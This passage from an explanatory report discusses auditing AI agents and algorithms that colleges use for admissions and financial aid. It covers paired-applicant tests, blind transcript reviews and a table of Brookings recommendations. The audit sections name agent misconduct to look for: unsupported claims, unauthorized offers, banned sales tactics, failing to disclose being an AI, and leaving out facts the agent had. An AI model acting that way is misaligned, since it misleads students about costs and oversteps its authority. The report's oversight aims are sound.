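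A college could check whether applicants' remarks to the agent affect their aid by creating two fictional applicants who are identical except that one tells the agent they have no other offer. If their awards differ, information from the conversation is affecting the price. Outsiders can't safely run this test on a live aid office, because they would have to submit false federal aid forms. The college could run it in a copy of its own system, with an independent auditor present.

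Omissions are harder to find than lies because a transcript contains only what the agent said. *Selling in the Wild* describes a thorough audit of statements. Reviewers read a random sample that included 2,000 conversations from each AI agent, plus every conversation that a monitor or complaint had flagged. They did not know which system they were reading, and they marked unsupported claims, unauthorized offers, banned tactics, and failures to hand over to a person or identify as an AI when asked.

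A college could add a list of facts that students need at each stage. Before a student pays a deposit, the list might include the net price, the loans, the conditions for keeping a scholarship, and the actual deadline for deciding. The agent's log should also record what information the agent had. If it had the four-year price but gave only the first-year price, auditors can see that it left out information it had. They would also need to check whether it left out such facts more often with some groups of students than with others. These records would contain details of teenagers' finances, so the college should restrict access to them and delete them after the audit.

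### Checking outcomes by aid offer

Colleges should also compare retention, graduation and debt among students just above and below the cut-offs for larger awards, as Aulck did for enrollment at the University of Washington. If students who narrowly missed a larger award borrow more and drop out more often, the college has good evidence that its smaller awards are too small.

Brookings recommends that colleges estimate retention and graduation under any aid plan that an enrollment algorithm proposes, or require their vendor to provide the estimates. It thinks optimizing for a combination of yield and student success would be even better. This is one of several recommendations, each with a drawback. The drawbacks in the table are inferences.

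| Brookings' recommendation | Likely cost to the college |
| --- | --- |
| Keep predicted enrollment out of admission decisions | It loses one way to raise yield |
| Keep yield algorithms out of need-based aid | More grants go to students who would have come anyway |
| Include graduation in the objective | It needs years of records, and may start avoiding risky students |
| Use models that staff can interpret | Predictions may be less accurate |
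| Audit for bias and publish the main results | It may reveal problems that bring complaints or lawsuits |
| Let people alone decide some randomly chosen awards, then compare | It takes staff time, and people are inconsistent too |
| Employ a data scientist who can challenge the vendor | A small college may struggle to afford the salary |
| Do not reduce average aid per student | It gives up savings that vendors advertise |

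Keeping yield algorithms out of need-based aid is the most debatable of these. It would stop a college from giving a poor student less because the student has nowhere else to go. But in the Hungarian simulation, taking price sensitivity into account helped poorer applicants on average, and the cautious plan in the Memphis simulation nearly doubled need-based grants. A college could instead guarantee a minimum grant for each level of need and let the model raise it but never lower it. This would protect students with few options while still letting the college spend extra money where it makes the most difference.

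The college needs the data scientist so that someone there can check the vendor's work. If the position cost $120,000 a year, it would use up the net tuition of six students like the one in the first section. Several small colleges could share the position.
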